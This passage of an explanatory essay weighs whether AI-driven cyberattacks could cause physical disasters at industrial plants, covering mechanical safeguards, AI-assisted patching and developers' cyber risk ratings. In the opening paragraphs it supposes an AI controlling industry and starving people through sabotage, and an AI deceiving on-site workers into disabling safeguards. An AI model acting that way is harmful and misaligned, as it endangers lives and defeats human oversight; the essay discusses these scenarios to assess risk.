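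Lasting disruption is the most plausible way round these limits. One reader of the essay suggests that an AI in charge of industry and logistics could sabotage food production until most people starved or froze. Relief valves would not prevent this. However, the scenario assumes that people have already handed over most production and can't take it back, which is a much larger step than breaking into a control network. Another reader objects that the essay's story depends on robot factories, drones and virus laboratories, so people could prevent its ending by keeping control of such equipment. Plant engineers do much the same when they limit what a machine can do, whoever is giving the commands.

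The definition of "cyberattack alone" includes attacks that deceive people, and a deceived worker can change things that a computer cannot. Nobody could turn the key at Petro Rabigh over a network, but a sufficiently convincing message might have persuaded someone on site to turn it. Similarly, a cyberattack alone cannot reset a relief valve unless it fools someone into doing it. Deception is less reliable than sending a command, because a person standing beside the equipment can notice that an instruction makes no sense or ask a colleague about it, but it is also where greater intelligence would help the attacker most.

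### Defenders with the same tools

Owners and security companies can use AI as well. OpenAI reserves its GPT-5.5-Cyber model for vetted security companies and researchers. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI released a more capable version that refuses fewer requests. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI's Astra Just Crossed A Line. Now The Rules Get More Complicated* describes a similar plan for the stronger Astra, in which a group of testers gets the most advanced cyber functions before OpenAI widens access for defence. The aim is for defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers can use them.

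Using AI to fix flaws works best where the fixes can be installed quickly. Suppose attackers can exploit a new flaw in a controller within a week, but the plant installs updates only during a yearly shutdown. The flaw then stays open for six months on average. If AI cuts the time needed to write the fix from a month to a day, the plant is hardly any safer.

How quickly organisations change may therefore matter more than the AI's capabilities. Slow organisations may take years to let AI run their plants, which leaves fewer ways for an AI to cause an accident. They may also take years to fix known weaknesses, as the slow uptake of the cheap remedy for the Aurora attack suggests. Attackers have to wait for an opportunity, but not for a budget or a safety review. Mechanical safeguards suit slow organisations because the owner of a relief valve has to test and maintain it but doesn't have to keep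 up with attackers.

Greater intelligence may help defenders most by improving the plant's engineering. An AI could read thousands of old hazard studies and pick out vessels whose relief calculations are missing, or reactions that nobody has tested. At Louisville, such a search might have connected the undocumented relief system with the company's earlier tests on another product. The owner could then have tested the ingredients and measured the pipe, which a remote attacker cannot do. This helps only if the owner acts on the results and hackers do not steal the list of weaknesses first.

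### What developers' safety frameworks assume

AI developers already make decisions on the assumption that hacking could cause physical harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives a model the "High" cyber rating if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes a High model as one that could develop working exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with stealthy "industrial intrusion operations aimed at real-world effects".

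A model reaches the higher "Critical" rating if it can find and exploit unknown flaws without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's rule was to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the rating. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and, according to Financial Express, judged that the new safeguards reduced the risk enough for release.

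OpenAI introduced the framework in 2023 and issued the current version, version 2, in April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has its own risk tiers for cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, provides for risk reports and outside reviews of them.

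OpenAI's table of thresholds links exploits for all software to a possible catastrophe without mentioning safety instrumented systems, relief valves or the amount of dangerous material on a site. The ratings therefore measure how well a model can reach a network and take over its computers, and OpenAI assumes that the rest of an attack might succeed. This is a sensible precaution for a company that cannot inspect the world's plants before releasing a model. But a Critical rating is evidence about the model, so engineers at a refinery cannot use it to judge whether their reactor could burst.

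OpenAI's assumption also does not depend on explosions, because OpenAI counts economic damage as severe harm. A long blackout could qualify even if every relief valve worked. Its framework covers more than hacking. It lists "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, as an area for further research. According to the framework, this includes deceiving people when an attack requires it.
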